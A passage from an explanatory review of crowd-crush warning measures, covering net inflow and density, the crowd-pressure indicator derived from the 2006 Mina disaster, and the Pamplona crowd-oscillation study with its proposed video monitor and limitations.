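Density in an area A changes at the rate

dρ/dt = (arrivals − departures) / A.

If 200 more people enter the 280 square metres than leave each minute, the average density rises by about 0.7 people per square metre per minute. It goes from four to seven people per square metre in 4.2 minutes. That leaves little time to close a gate, and people already past the gate will keep arriving after it closes.

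Even this may be optimistic, because dense crowds leave more slowly. Suppose 600 people arrive and 400 leave each minute, and departures fall to a third of that rate once the density reaches six. The surplus then rises from 200 to 467 people a minute, and the density goes from six to seven in 36 seconds instead of 84.

Net inflow, the number of arrivals minus departures, gives earlier warning than density because density rises only as net inflow accumulates. Suppose the surplus of 200 begins at a density of one person per square metre. That density is no cause for concern, but at this rate it will reach seven in 8.4 minutes. An operator who watches net inflow can act immediately, whereas an alarm set at a density of four would sound 4.2 minutes later, after half that time has passed.

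In Oberhagemann's videos of moving crowds, density fluctuated by 0.5 to 2 people per square metre within a minute or two. So an operator might need several minutes to tell a steady rise of 0.7 people per square metre per minute from a brief increase as a group passes.

Planners can make the same comparison before an event. Wembley had 98 turnstiles in use, each able to admit 660 people an hour, so together they could admit 1,078 people a minute. If the route beyond the turnstiles can carry fewer people per minute, a crowd will build up there whenever the turnstiles work at full capacity. Johansson and colleagues advise that outflow capacity should never be smaller than inflow capacity, and recommend a 30 per cent safety margin.

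Net inflow cannot replace density, because small counting errors add up. A system that misses one in 100 of 600 arrivals a minute misses 360 people in an hour, or 1.3 per square metre in this example. Net inflow also cannot reveal when people bunch together inside the area. At the Love Parade in Duisburg, people packed in around stopped parade floats. When the floats moved off, people had to get out of the way, and Oberhagemann's photograph shows waves of pressure spreading through the crowd.

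### Why one limit does not suit every crowd

Johansson and colleagues fitted the same speed curve to several sets of measurements, allowing the maximum density to vary. The best-fitting maximum was 5.6 people per square metre for one Western data set and 10.8 for the pilgrims. A density of five people per square metre is therefore about 90 per cent of the maximum for the Western data set, but only about 46 per cent of the maximum for the pilgrims.

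Oberhagemann corrects for body size with a medical formula for body surface area, S = √(LM/3600), where L is height in centimetres and M is weight in kilograms. A reference person of 1.80 metres and 75 kg has a surface area of 1.94 square metres. Japanese students of about 1.60 metres and 55 kg have 1.56, so eight of them on a square metre of floor count as 8 × 1.56 / 1.94, or about 6.4 reference people. The correction makes measurements easier to compare, but Johansson and colleagues warn that simple scaling cannot capture everything. Preferred distances and walking speeds also vary between cultures, and density can still change after bodies cover the whole floor.

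Clothing affects how densely people can stand. Oberhagemann allows 0.11 square metres per person for the body alone and 0.15 with clothing and feet, which lowers the maximum density from 9.3 to 6.6 people per square metre. A limit of six people per square metre that leaves some room in summer could therefore be close to the maximum in winter, when people wear thicker clothes.

Oberhagemann writes that even two people per square metre may be too many on wet, slippery ground, because people are more likely to fall. On slopes and stairs, people can also fall downhill onto others. Fruin writes that in the New York basketball disaster of 1991, pressure from above pushed people queuing on a staircase onto a small landing in front of closed doors. A density limit calculated for a level floor would not have been safe there.

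Walking people need room for their legs, which helps explain why the Green Guide allowed a lower density for moving crowds than for standing ones. Coordination also affects flow. Fruin, as Still quotes him, reports that marching soldiers with 0.56 square metres each can pass at 157 per metre of width per minute. The later edition of the Green Guide allows 82 people per metre per minute for ordinary crowds on level ground. One group may therefore flow freely at a density that would jam another.

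Density also leaves out how many rows deep the crowd is. Oberhagemann estimates that 10 to 12 rows of people steadily pushing forward are enough to put a potentially fatal load on the front row. At six people per square metre, three rows in a lift cannot build up the same force as 50 rows in a field.

### Is local density the best indicator of danger?

In 2014, Helbing and colleagues called local density the most accurate indicator of danger, which seemed to contradict the earlier work on the pilgrims. In 2007, Helbing and colleagues had written that local densities were "not enough" to identify critical times and places precisely, and in 2008 Johansson and colleagues wrote that density was "not the optimum indicator". Dirk Helbing and Anders Johansson co-wrote all three papers.

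Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' different purposes. The 2014 passage belongs to a set of simple rules, mainly for organisers of small and medium-sized events who cannot afford elaborate monitoring. It compares density with late signs such as falls and calls for help. According to the passage, stop-and-go waves tend to appear above two to four people per square metre and crowd turbulence above four to seven, depending on body size. These ranges are useful to an organiser deciding whether to stop admitting people.

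The earlier papers dealt with a huge crowd that was dense almost everywhere. A density alarm could have continued for hours, and the security forces could not be everywhere at once. They needed to know which of the many packed places was about to become dangerous, and they could not determine this from density.

The statements are therefore compatible if density shows where a crush is possible and another measure is needed to show when and where one is about to happen. Taken literally, however, "most accurate" conflicts with the 2007 paper's description of density multiplied by velocity variance as the "decisive quantity". The 2014 passage does not compare the two measures, and its claim is too strong for a monitor that can measure movement as well as count people. A low density limit is a sound reason to hold back arrivals, but using a limit of four to predict injury would have given false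 alarms at Wembley on ordinary match days.

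## Velocity variance and the Mina disaster of 2006

Helbing and colleagues proposed identifying which of many packed places is about to become dangerous by measuring how unevenly people move. They based the proposal on video of a single disaster. On 12 January 2006, pilgrims at Mina, near Mecca, were walking towards the Jamarat Bridge to throw stones at three pillars, a ritual of the Hajj. More than 300 of them died in a crowd accident in front of the entrance to the bridge, according to Physics World's *"Crowd turbulence" has deadly consequences*.

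The site had few obvious hazards. The ground was flat and practically open, the entrance was 44 metres wide, and few people were walking in the opposite direction. But up to three million pilgrims perform the ritual within 24 hours, and on that day about two-thirds of them did so within seven hours.

### What the camera recorded

Johansson and colleagues describe how twelve fixed cameras on high poles filmed the stoning ritual over three days. The camera above the entrance stood on a 35-metre pole and looked almost straight down on an area of 27.7 by 22.5 metres. It took eight frames a second at 25 pixels per metre, so each head covered about 15 to 25 pixels. Software searched every frame for round shapes, and a neural network checked whether they were heads. The change in a head's position from one frame to the next gave the person's velocity.

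Helbing and colleagues analysed the 45 minutes from 11:45 to 12:30. They used only the central 20 by 14 metres, because the software was less reliable near the edges of the picture. They obtained more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities, or about 1,400 people per frame and five per square metre. In field tests, the software was about 95 per cent accurate.

Umbrellas hid some pilgrims, and about four times as many people carried one at noon as an hour earlier. Johansson and colleagues could correct the average density for this fairly easily. Local densities were harder to correct because one umbrella can cover much of the area around a point.

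### Stop-and-go waves from 11:53

The pilgrims had moved smoothly for hours. At 11:53 they began to stop and start in waves that travelled backwards through the crowd for more than 30 metres. A new wave came about every 45 seconds, and this continued for over 20 minutes. The researchers noticed the waves when they played the video at ten times its normal speed.

The waves began when the flow out of the recorded area fell below 0.8 people per metre of width per second. Helbing and Johansson (2013) explain how such waves arise in *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*. A stopped person waits for a gap large enough to step into, then leaves a gap behind that the next person can fill, so people move forwards while gaps move backwards. Several people often compete for the same gap and hold each other up. As they grow impatient, they accept smaller gaps, so the crowd packs more tightly.

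At Mina the waves appeared about 35 minutes before the accident, much earlier than the other warning signs. They spread over a large area, so they are a poor guide to where an accident will happen, and they do not always lead to one. Johansson and colleagues also saw them in recordings from other places.

### Crowd turbulence from 12:19

At 12:19 the regular waves became irregular movement. People stood so close together that the crowd carried them in all directions, sometimes backwards. Helbing and colleagues named this crowd turbulence, although they found no large eddies like those in a turbulent river. The crowd broke into clusters of people who moved together, and neighbouring clusters slipped past each other. Later researchers, by contrast, have described the motion of packed crowds as periodic.

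The researchers compare the slipping to an earthquake. Bodies hold each other in place while stress builds up, then the crowd gives way and releases it. They measured how far the crowd moved between stops, counting any local speed below 0.1 metres per second as a stop. Over a wide range of lengths, a movement twice as long was about a quarter as common. There was therefore no typical length, and a series of small shoves did not mean that a large one was unlikely. The largest carried people 12 metres or more.

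Some people stumbled. The moving crowd carried those behind onto them, and the resulting crowd collapse spread over a growing area.

### When the accident began

Helbing and colleagues write that the accident started about ten minutes after turbulence set in, which would be about 12:29. They published slightly different times in a short companion paper, *Crowd turbulence* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007).

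| Time | Event | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| 11:53 | Stop-and-go waves begin; flow falls below 0.8 people per metre per second | Main study |
| 12:16 | First warning signs | Companion paper |
| 12:19 | Turbulence begins; crowd pressure passes 0.02/s² | Main study |
| 12:27 | Displacements and spread of speeds, both in relative terms, reach their highest values | Companion paper |
| 12:28 | Accident begins | Companion paper |
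| About 12:29 | Accident begins | Calculated from "about 10 minutes" in the main study |

The two papers' times for the accident differ by no more than about a minute, but their warnings are three minutes apart. The companion paper uses different measures, the relative size of people's displacements and the relative spread of their speeds. It also smooths the data over a radius of 1.4 metres instead of 1 metre. The lead time was between nine and twelve minutes, depending on which warning is used.

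That is little time to relieve a crowd this large. Johansson and colleagues advise acting much earlier, at the latest when stop-and-go waves appear.

### Crowd pressure and its threshold

Helbing and colleagues define crowd pressure as

P = ρ × Var(v),

where ρ is the density and Var(v) is the velocity variance, the average squared difference between the velocities and their mean. The square root of the variance is the velocity spread, in metres per second. If everyone walks in the same direction at the same speed, the spread is zero, and so is P, however dense the crowd is.

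To calculate P, the researchers first smooth the velocities. The velocity at each point is an average over the people nearby, with the same bell-shaped weights of radius R that they use for density. They then calculate the variance in one of two ways:

- For a curve over time, they compare the velocities at different places at the same moment and multiply the variance by the average density of the area.
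- For a map, they compare the velocities at one place at different times and multiply the variance by the average density there.

P passed the threshold of 0.02/s² at 12:19, when turbulence began. The accident started when P reached its peak.

### The argument for preferring it to density

Besides density, which was high almost everywhere in the picture, Johansson and colleagues tested two other candidates, both calculated from the average velocities at each place. These were convergence, which shows where people flow together and density should therefore rise, and rotation, which shows where the flow turns. Neither indicated the time or place of the accident. Crowd pressure was highest in the area where people first fell, and it peaked at about the time they fell.

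Johansson and colleagues add that an alarm based on P would sound only briefly and point to a particular place, unlike a density alarm at the Hajj.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages over the whole period from 11:45 to 12:30, including the first minute or two of the accident, so no operator could have had it beforehand. It also mixes turbulence with ordinary slowing down. Suppose that people passing a given spot walk at 0.5 metres per second for half the period and at 0.1 for the other half, always at the same speed as their neighbours. The standard deviation of their speed over time is 0.2 metres per second. At five people per square metre, P is then 0.2/s², ten times the threshold, without any turbulence. The whole area slowed down that morning, so this probably does not explain why the peak lay where people fell, but it does mean that the threshold cannot be applied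 to such a map.

### Does crowd pressure rise with contact force?

The name "pressure" comes from the physics of gases, in which molecules exert pressure by hitting the walls. If a crowd behaved like a gas, the force on each metre of wall would be half a person's mass multiplied by P. For people of 70 kg and a P of 0.02/s², that is 0.7 newtons per metre, or the weight of about 70 grams on each metre. The loads that stop people from breathing are more than a thousand times greater and come from sustained contact between bodies, which the formula leaves out.

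Any link between P and the load on a person's chest must therefore be indirect. Helbing and colleagues say in a footnote that P is not the mechanical pressure people experience. They consider it "likely" that the two rise together, at least when fluctuations in force are averaged out, but they had no force measurements to check this.

In a crowd that can still move, there is good reason to expect a link between velocity variance and the forces between bodies. Helbing and colleagues saw in close-up video that people in the turbulent crowd pushed to gain space, and pushing increases those forces and moves people about.

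*Pedestrian collective motion in competitive room evacuation* (Garcimartín, Pastor and colleagues, 2017) provides some support. In this experiment in Spain, 95 volunteers left a gym through a door 69 centimetres wide, ten times without intentional contact, ten times with soft contact and 13 times with moderate pushing. A strip of sensors on the doorpost counted how often the pressure on any part of it exceeded 3 kg per square centimetre. This count and the crowd pressure, P, both rose as people became more competitive. Near the door, density did not differ significantly between soft contact and moderate pushing, at nearly eight people per square metre, but P clearly did. A monitor that measured only density would have missed this difference.

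However, the experiment compares three sets of runs rather than successive moments, so it shows that people who push more produce a higher P, but not that P is high whenever the force is high. The sensor broke during the tests, which left readings from only six of the 13 runs with pushing. The force on a doorpost is also a poor proxy for the force on the chest of someone in the middle of a crowd.

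The same experiment gives a reason for doubt. When people pushed hardest, those at the sides of the door moved more slowly. Garcimartín and colleagues explain that pushes from opposite sides balanced and held people in place until an imbalance caused a sudden movement. The earthquake comparison also implies that the load builds up while the crowd is still and drops when the crowd slips. P would then be lowest just before the load peaks. P and the load might still rise together when averaged over many such cycles, but a load lasting a few minutes can kill, so a monitor cannot rely on a long average.

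The extreme case is a wedged crowd, in which Chatagnon and colleagues warn of chest compression and fainting. If everyone stops moving, P is zero, and *Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations* (Yu and Johansson, 2007) states that there is no turbulence.

The crowd at Mina never stopped completely, even at ten people per square metre. Everyone wanted to go forward, and the space was open. Johansson and colleagues expect the Mina data to differ from data on dense crowds that stand still, such as those on an underground platform or in front of a stage. The footnote's assumption is least reliable in such places, because people may be squeezed without going anywhere.

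"Mechanical pressure" can also mean more than one quantity. *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* lists density multiplied by speed variance among the usual substitutes for measuring force. In its simulations, however, wall pressure and individual peak loads often moved in opposite directions. If real crowds do the same, P cannot rise with both.

P is probably a better indicator of falls than of suffocation. Violent, uneven movement makes people lose their balance, and the accident at Mina started when people fell, not when people suffocated on their feet in a motionless crowd.

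### Three invented crowds

The following examples illustrate the threshold using hypothetical densities and velocity spreads. The calculation uses each person's velocity without smoothing.

| Crowd | People per m² | Velocity spread (m/s) | P (1/s²) | Alarm at 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed crowd at the threshold | 6 | 0.058 | 0.020 | Only just |
| Jammed crowd | 8 | 0.03 | 0.007 | No |
| Loose walkers | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 | Yes |

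In the packed crowd, the alarm depends on a spread in velocity of about 6 centimetres per second. That is less than the 10 centimetres per second that Helbing and colleagues use as the cutoff for a stopped crowd. Someone watching the video at normal speed would hardly notice it.

An alarm based on P would miss the jammed crowd. This crowd is denser than the packed one and may be under a greater load, but its P is 0.007, compared with 0.020 for the packed crowd. If the packed crowd jammed, an operator would see P fall and might conclude that the danger was passing. P falls because the formula squares the spread of velocities. Halving the spread divides P by four, and the density would have to quadruple to compensate, which is impossible when there are already six people per square metre.

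The loose walkers trigger a false alarm. They move at different speeds and a few cross the path of the rest, as on any shopping street, yet P is nine times the threshold. Designers can prevent this fairly easily by ignoring P below a density of, say, four people per square metre. A minimum density doesn't help detect the jammed crowd if the alarm still requires a high P. A monitor would need a separate alarm for high density with little or no movement.

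### Smoothing and camera noise

Smoothing can change these results considerably. If each person's velocity differs from the mean independently of the neighbours' velocities, smoothing with radius R reduces crowd pressure to roughly

P = s² / (2πR²),

where s is the spread of the individual velocities. The density cancels out, because in a denser crowd each average includes more people. For the loose walkers, an R of 1 metre gives a P of 0.014/s² and no alarm. An R of 0.7 metres gives 0.029/s² and an alarm.

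Smoothing removes much less of the movement when neighbours move together, as the clusters at Mina did. It therefore makes P a better detector of turbulence, because it suppresses differences between individual walkers and keeps the movements that whole groups share. But it also makes the threshold of 0.02/s² impossible to interpret without knowing R. Johansson and colleagues say that the threshold depends on R, and perhaps on the kind of crowd, and that users have to calibrate it.

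Tracking errors also raise P. At 25 pixels per metre, one pixel is 4 centimetres, and the video runs at eight frames a second. If the software misplaces a head by one pixel between frames, a person standing still seems to move at 0.32 metres per second. That is more than five times the spread that would trigger the alarm in the packed crowd.

| How velocity is calculated | P from jitter alone, at 6 people per m² |
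|---|---|
| Frame to frame, no smoothing | 0.61 |
| Frame to frame, smoothed with R = 1 m | 0.016 |
| Over one second, no smoothing | 0.010 |
| Over one second, smoothed with R = 1 m | 0.0003 |

These figures assume a typical error of one pixel that is independent from person to person. With no averaging, a motionless crowd would set off the alarm continuously. With smoothing alone, jitter would still account for four-fifths of the threshold. Averaging over both time and neighbours makes the jitter negligible, but too much averaging hides short shoves.

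Helbing and colleagues write that they could determine even small average speeds by averaging many measurements. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average speed, but in a variance they are squared and always add up, so the averaging has to come before the squaring.

Walking also adds noise, because heads sway with each step. Garcimartín and colleagues measured velocity over 1.5 seconds to smooth out the sway. Satellite positioning is much less precise than a camera. Zhang, Lai and Miranskyy (2018), in *The Impact of Position Errors on Crowd Simulation*, cite errors of roughly 4 to 8 metres for phones and personal trackers. They added position errors to simulated crowds on a simplified Jamarat Bridge and applied alarms based on crowd pressure, force and density. The estimated probability of an accident changed significantly as the errors grew, and a Kalman filter, a standard method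 for removing noise, could not fully correct this.

### How strong is the evidence?

The threshold comes from one fatal accident. Helbing and colleagues set it at the value of P when turbulence began, so the same 45 minutes cannot also be used to test it. A test would require fixing the value in advance and applying it to other crowds.

Their only comparison was with recordings of the same place from the Hajj of 2005, when P did not reach such high values and no accident occurred. This fits their argument, but they do not say whether P passed 0.02/s² that year. If it did, the threshold would have given a false alarm. Even if it did not, one year with an accident and one without are far too few to estimate how often the alarm would be wrong.

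An alarm that predicted deaths from turbulence alone would probably be wrong often. Turbulent waves occur at dozens of crowded events every year according to the main study, and at hundreds according to the companion paper. Crowd accidents happen only about once a month worldwide, and not all of them involve turbulence, so most turbulence must pass without a disaster. An alarm might still be worthwhile when no disaster follows, since people can fall in any turbulent crowd.

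The safe Hajj that followed does not test the threshold either. The Saudi authorities introduced automated counting of pilgrims, but they also enlarged the stoning pillars, made the routes one-way, scheduled groups and cleared squatters from the streets. Any of these changes could have prevented an accident.

Later studies have reproduced the pattern mostly in simulations. Yu and Johansson simulated two streams of people merging in a 40 by 20 metre area. As the density rose, P stayed low and then shot up. To get this result, they had to add a strong repulsion between people at very short distances, representing the desire for more space. The simulated people could not fall, so the model cannot show whether a high P leads to accidents.

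Golas, Narain and Lin (2014), in *Continuum Modeling of Crowd Turbulence*, explained the jump by friction between bodies instead. Without friction, their simulated crowd did not become turbulent. P stayed below the threshold of 0.02/s² during stop-and-go waves, which suggests that the threshold can distinguish these waves from turbulence. P passed the threshold at a local density of seven people per square metre in a scene based on Mina, but at 5.5 in one based on the Love Parade in Duisburg. This supports the claim that density alone does not determine when turbulence begins. However, friction in the model also reaches full strength at a density of 5.5, so this rule may partly explain the Duisburg result. Golas and colleagues say that they could not check the model further because they lacked detailed data from real crowds.

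The gym experiment is the most direct challenge to the threshold. P was well above 0.02/s² in all three sets of runs, including those where volunteers avoided intentional contact. Garcimartín and colleagues attribute this to the narrow door and expect much lower values on a wide bridge. They also calculated the variance differently, by comparing velocities at the same stage of repeated runs. A real event happens only once, so a monitor could not do this. Changing their smoothing width from about 0.6 to 1.1 metres made little difference, which suggests the choice of radius matters less in some settings than in others.

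| Work | Variance taken over | Relation to 0.02/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Helbing and colleagues, curve | Places in the area, at one moment | Passed as turbulence began |
| Golas and colleagues, simulations | Either places or times | Passed at 7 or 5.5 people per m², depending on the scene |
| Garcimartín and colleagues, gym | Repeated runs | Exceeded in every set of runs |

Thirteen years after the study, crowd pressure still had little support beyond Mina. *Systematic experimental investigation of the obstacle effect during non-competitive and extremely competitive evacuations* (Feliciani, Zuriguel and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the measures that researchers had not tested in multiple scenarios.

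Johansson and colleagues proposed that operators watch sped-up video with the crowd pressure P overlaid, rather than use the threshold as an automatic alarm. Stop-and-go waves and turbulence are easy to see in sped-up video, and the overlay lets operators look for places where P is higher than in the surrounding crowd, which does not require a universal threshold. Operators would still have to check the packed places where the overlay shows almost no movement.

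## Collective oscillations in packed crowds

On 6 July each year, more than 5,000 people squeeze into the square in front of the city hall in Pamplona, Spain, for the Chupinazo, the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival. They go home without serious injuries. In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) report filming the ceremony in four different years and finding that the crowd moves in slow circles once it is dense enough. They propose using this motion as a warning sign.

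### Four years of video from one square

The square is about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. Gu and colleagues filmed it from balconies on the fourth and fifth floors in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and mainly studied the hour before the festival opens at noon. During that hour, people receive no signal about how to move. At first they sing, dance and push each other lightly. Once the square is packed, they mostly try to protect themselves, while latecomers keep pushing in from the entrances.

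Software found the heads in each picture and counted them in squares about 1.5 metres wide. Its totals differed from manual counts by less than 5 per cent. The average density rose steadily to nearly six people per square metre, with nine in some places. These figures come from 2022 to 2024 because the 2019 pictures were not good enough for counting.

The researchers measured movement with particle image velocimetry, a method borrowed from fluid mechanics. It takes a small patch of the picture, finds where the same pattern appears about half a second later, and calculates a velocity from the shift. It works without telling individual people apart.

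About 30 minutes before the opening, when the average density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, the crowd's movement, which had been weak and steady, abruptly began to grow, with sudden bursts. The fastest patches were only a few metres across, but people moved in the same direction across areas more than ten metres wide. Gu and Guiselin estimate in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable* that about 500 people moved together.

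Within the square, local speed was unrelated to local density, so a density map would not have shown an operator where the crowd was moving most violently.

### One orbit every 18 seconds

Gu and colleagues looked for a rhythm with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular oscillations and gives the strength of each. The result is a frequency spectrum. Below about four people per square metre, the spectrum of the crowd's velocity had no peak except at zero frequency. Above that density it had a clear peak at ω₀ = 0.35 ± 0.05 radians per second, which corresponds to a period of

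T = 2π / ω₀ ≈ 18 seconds.

This is much slower than any rhythm of the human body, so dancing or shuffling does not explain it.

The direction of movement changed regularly, but the speed did not. If people had been swaying back and forth, they would have stopped twice in every cycle, so their speed would have changed regularly too. Tracks of individual heads confirmed that people were moving in rough circles. Clockwise and anticlockwise orbits were equally common.

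The radius of a circular orbit is the speed divided by ω₀, so someone moving at 10 centimetres per second follows a circle with a radius of 29 centimetres. A person watching a crowd of thousands on a screen would easily miss such a small orbit.

The period of the oscillations is proportional to the width of the crowd, measured along its shortest side, at about 0.78 seconds per metre. When a security team splits the crowd in two after the opening to let musicians through, both halves oscillate faster.

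| Crowd | Width (m) | Period according to this rule (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pamplona, before the opening | 23.1 | 18 |
| Pamplona, the two parts after the split | 10.0 and 9.1 | 7.8 and 7.1 |
| Love Parade, Duisburg | 11 | 8.6 |

Three of the four widths lie between 9 and 11 metres, so the rule is based on comparing one wide crowd with three narrow ones. It may not hold for a field 100 metres across, where it would give a period of 78 seconds.

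### A mechanical model of the orbits

Gu and colleagues explain the orbits by treating the crowd as one mass that its surroundings hold in place like a spring:

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku

dp/dt = −γ_p p + γ_p βv − α²(p × v) × p

Here v is the crowd's velocity, u is its displacement from its resting position and p is the propulsion from people pushing against the ground with their feet. In the first equation, −γv is a drag that slows the crowd and −ku is the force from neighbours and walls that pushes it back towards its resting position.

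The second equation describes how the propulsion changes. The propulsion fades at a rate γ_p unless something renews it. The β term represents people starting to push in the direction they are moving. Benjamin Guiselin, quoted in Physics World's *Modelling the motion of confined crowds could help prevent crushing incidents* (2025), calls this the windsock effect. The last term is the weathercock effect, in which the crowd resists and its propulsion turns away from the direction of movement. The movement then follows the propulsion, which turns away again, so both keep rotating.

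The crowd stays quiet while β is small and starts to orbit when

β > γ + k / γ_p,

that is, when the windsock effect overcomes drag and confinement. Density does not appear in this condition. Gu and colleagues compare a rising β in the model with a rising density in the square, so the figure of four people per square metre is a measurement from Pamplona and not a prediction of the theory.

The weathercock term is the weakest part of the explanation. Without it, the model doesn't produce orbits at a steady speed, but its physical origin is "still murky", according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025). The model also assumes everyone is alike and the surroundings are uniform, as the physicist Claudio Hernández points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Analysis of how the human tide of the chupinazo in San Fermín*.

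### The referees' objections

Nature published the anonymous referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. The first referee praised the data but considered the circular motion "a detail" added to earlier findings on crowd turbulence. The referee also suggested other possible causes for the motion: new arrivals might fill small gaps and set off a chain of movements, and people's wish to stay near their friends might bend these into circles. The third referee suspected that streams of people from the side streets were stirring the crowd.

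Gu and colleagues replied to the third referee that such streams would carry people over long distances, not around small orbits. The streams could explain the rhythm only if people arrived in regular bursts, and then the crowd's speed would oscillate as well. This answers the objection well but does not prove that the model's own terms are right. The first referee was still unconvinced by the theory after the revision, partly because it relies on people actively pushing against the ground in a crowd that is almost standing still. The other two referees recommended publication.

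The second referee's objection matters more for a monitor. In a 2013 experiment, up to 600 people waited in an area of 10 by 10 metres without any sign of oscillation, although at up to six people per square metre they were as dense as the crowd in Pamplona. Gu and colleagues answered that dense crowds "do not have to oscillate". Even the Pamplona crowd goes quiet when the mayor appears on the balcony. Gu and colleagues also accept that a crowd may be too small to oscillate.

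The absence of a peak therefore does not show that a packed crowd is safe. A wedged crowd, in which people can suffocate without moving, would not produce a peak either.

### A rival explanation based on balance

*When legs and bodies synchronize* traces the orbits to how people keep their balance. Each simulated person has an upper body and a pair of legs, which can move apart. When the upper body gets ahead of the legs, it tips further in that direction and the legs move to catch up. People's bodies and legs also repel those of their neighbours. If bodies tip quickly and legs respond slowly, the whole crowd starts to move in circles, with a period of about 12 seconds. With other settings, waves of high density cross the crowd instead.

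The simulation has 196 people on 49 square metres, or four per square metre, and no walls. Anyone who leaves on one side comes back on the other. In the model from Pamplona, walls are essential because nothing else pushes the crowd back. The measurements after the crowd split suggest that the period depends on the width of the square, which it should not if balance alone determined it. Balance may still supply the energy while the walls determine the period, but nobody has calibrated the two-level model against a real crowd.

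In this simulation, the circling crowd has little kinetic energy even though neighbours move almost perfectly in step. If real crowds behave the same way, the rhythm could become detectable before velocity variance rises much.

### How an oscillation monitor would work

The monitor that Gu and colleagues propose would run on ordinary video from a fixed camera:

1. Divide the picture into boxes and calculate a velocity for each from successive images.
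2. Take the last three minutes of velocities in each box and compute their frequency spectrum.
3. Average the spectra over all the boxes.
4. Look for a peak away from zero frequency. For a crowd 23 metres wide, it should be near 0.35 radians per second.
5. Move the window forward by one second, repeat the calculation, and raise an alarm when a peak appears.

The method does not require finding or following individuals, which is difficult in a packed crowd. It also depends less on exact scale than density and crowd pressure do. If the software treats one metre as 1.2 metres, every velocity is wrong by the same factor, but the peak stays at the same frequency.

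The video still needs some preparation. In Pamplona, the researchers trained software to mask large flags and balloons, and in 2019 they had to correct for the edges of shadows. A camera that sways slowly in the wind could also create a false peak, because the whole crowd would seem to move with it.

The main drawback of a three-minute window, which covers about ten cycles of 18 seconds, is slow detection. One minute after an oscillation begins, it fills only a third of the window, so its peak may be too weak to recognise. A shorter window reacts faster but separates frequencies less finely. Frequencies in a three-minute spectrum are 0.035 radians per second apart, a tenth of ω₀. In a 30-second spectrum they are 0.21 radians per second apart, and the window holds less than two cycles.

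The delay hardly mattered in Pamplona, because the density rose by only about 0.2 people per square metre in three minutes. In a space that gains 0.7 people per square metre every minute, the density would rise by 2.1 in the same time, from four to more than six. Narrow spaces partly offset this because their shorter oscillation periods reduce the delay. At a width of ten metres, ten cycles take 78 seconds.

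The fifth step is also unfinished, because Gu and colleagues do not say how high a peak has to be, or how long it has to last, before the alarm sounds. Without such a rule, nobody can count missed and false alarms.

### An earlier attempt to forecast a wave

In *Can high-density human collective motion be forecasted by spatiotemporal fluctuations?*, Bottinelli and Silverberg (2018) tried to predict a single surge from the small movements before it. They used 42 seconds of security video from a 2005 Oasis concert in Manchester attended by about 60,000 people. For 23 seconds the crowd jostled in apparently random directions. Then a wave of high density moved towards the stage and partly bounced off the barrier.

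*When dense crowds act like soft solids* (Bottinelli and Silverberg, 2019) measures displacements at 556 points in a crowd, each covering three or four people, and calculates how strongly movement at each point varied together with movement at every other. The results give the crowd's modes, the patterns in which it moves most easily. The paper compares these modes to the vibrations of balls joined by springs.

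The strongest mode before the wave closely matched the path the wave later took. This might help organisers decide where to reinforce a barrier or keep a gap. The timing was much less useful, because the modes changed only about one second before the wave entered the frame, and Bottinelli and Silverberg identified that change in hindsight, already knowing about the wave. The strongest mode had also strengthened twice earlier in the clip, when about 20 people moved along the same path without forming a large wave.

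Their method aims to predict where and when a particular surge will happen. The oscillation monitor only shows that a crowd has entered a state in which hundreds of people move together. This forecast is less precise but can come much earlier.

### Was the Love Parade crowd turbulent or periodic?

When several referees asked whether the findings applied outside Pamplona, Gu and colleagues analysed public video of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, recorded before the fatal crush. They found the same kind of orbits at a density of 8 ± 1 people per square metre, and concluded that such crowd movements "are not turbulent but periodic".

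The video is much poorer than the Pamplona recordings. The researchers chose two clips, of 102 and 25 seconds, because they showed large movements. At a period of 8.6 seconds, the clips contain about twelve and three cycles, respectively. The researchers estimated the density from a single frame of the shorter clip, using average shoulder width for scale. They could not correct for perspective. A tilted view makes a circle look like an ellipse, but it does not make straight swaying look circular, so the finding of orbits is more reliable than any speed or distance measured from these clips.

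The 11-metre width is less independent than the widths in Pamplona because it is the extent of the area in which the crowd oscillated, not a distance measured between walls.

According to Gu and colleagues, Ma and co-workers had already reported in 2013 that the crowd at the Love Parade moved periodically, but took the movement for swaying in a straight line. Helbing and Mukerji had instead described the same event as crowd turbulence.

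This dispute is partly about the meaning of "turbulence". In physics, the word means fluid motion that is chaotic in space and time, with eddies of many sizes. Helbing and colleagues used it more loosely for the movement at Mina. The crowds in Pamplona and Duisburg were also only partly regular, since their direction changed rhythmically but the strength of their surges was irregular.

The sites also differ in that people at Mina were walking and the crowd sometimes carried them many metres, whereas people in Pamplona were waiting and circled back close to where they had started. Gu and colleagues did not analyse the Mina video, so their results cannot show that the movement there was periodic. A frequency spectrum of the turbulent minutes at Mina would help settle the question.

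Irregular shoves do not produce a spectral peak, so an alarm that relies on detecting a rhythm could miss the kind of movement described at Mina. It could also confuse orbits with stop-and-go waves, which are also rhythmic. Software can tell the two apart by calculating separate spectra for speed and direction, because stop-and-go waves make the speed oscillate.

The Duisburg clips are also too short to show when the oscillations began. François Gu says in Yale Scientific's *Ordered Chaos* that the method might help prevent an accident "up to twenty minutes in advance". In Pamplona the oscillations began about 30 minutes before the crowd was at its densest, but no accident followed, so the lead time before an accident is unknown.

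### Why does Pamplona not end in disaster?

The Chupinazo crowd packs together and oscillates every year without a mass-fatality disaster. According to Physics Today, no serious injuries have ever been reported at the ceremony, which is more than a century old. An oscillation alarm meant to predict deaths would have raised false alarms in all four filmed years. It would have been right only about the Love Parade, which the researchers examined because they already knew that people had died there.

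Guiselin suggests in Physics World that organisers try to evacuate a space as soon as oscillations emerge. In Pamplona, that would have meant clearing the square about half an hour before each opening. A density limit of four people per square metre would have meant evacuating it at about the same time.

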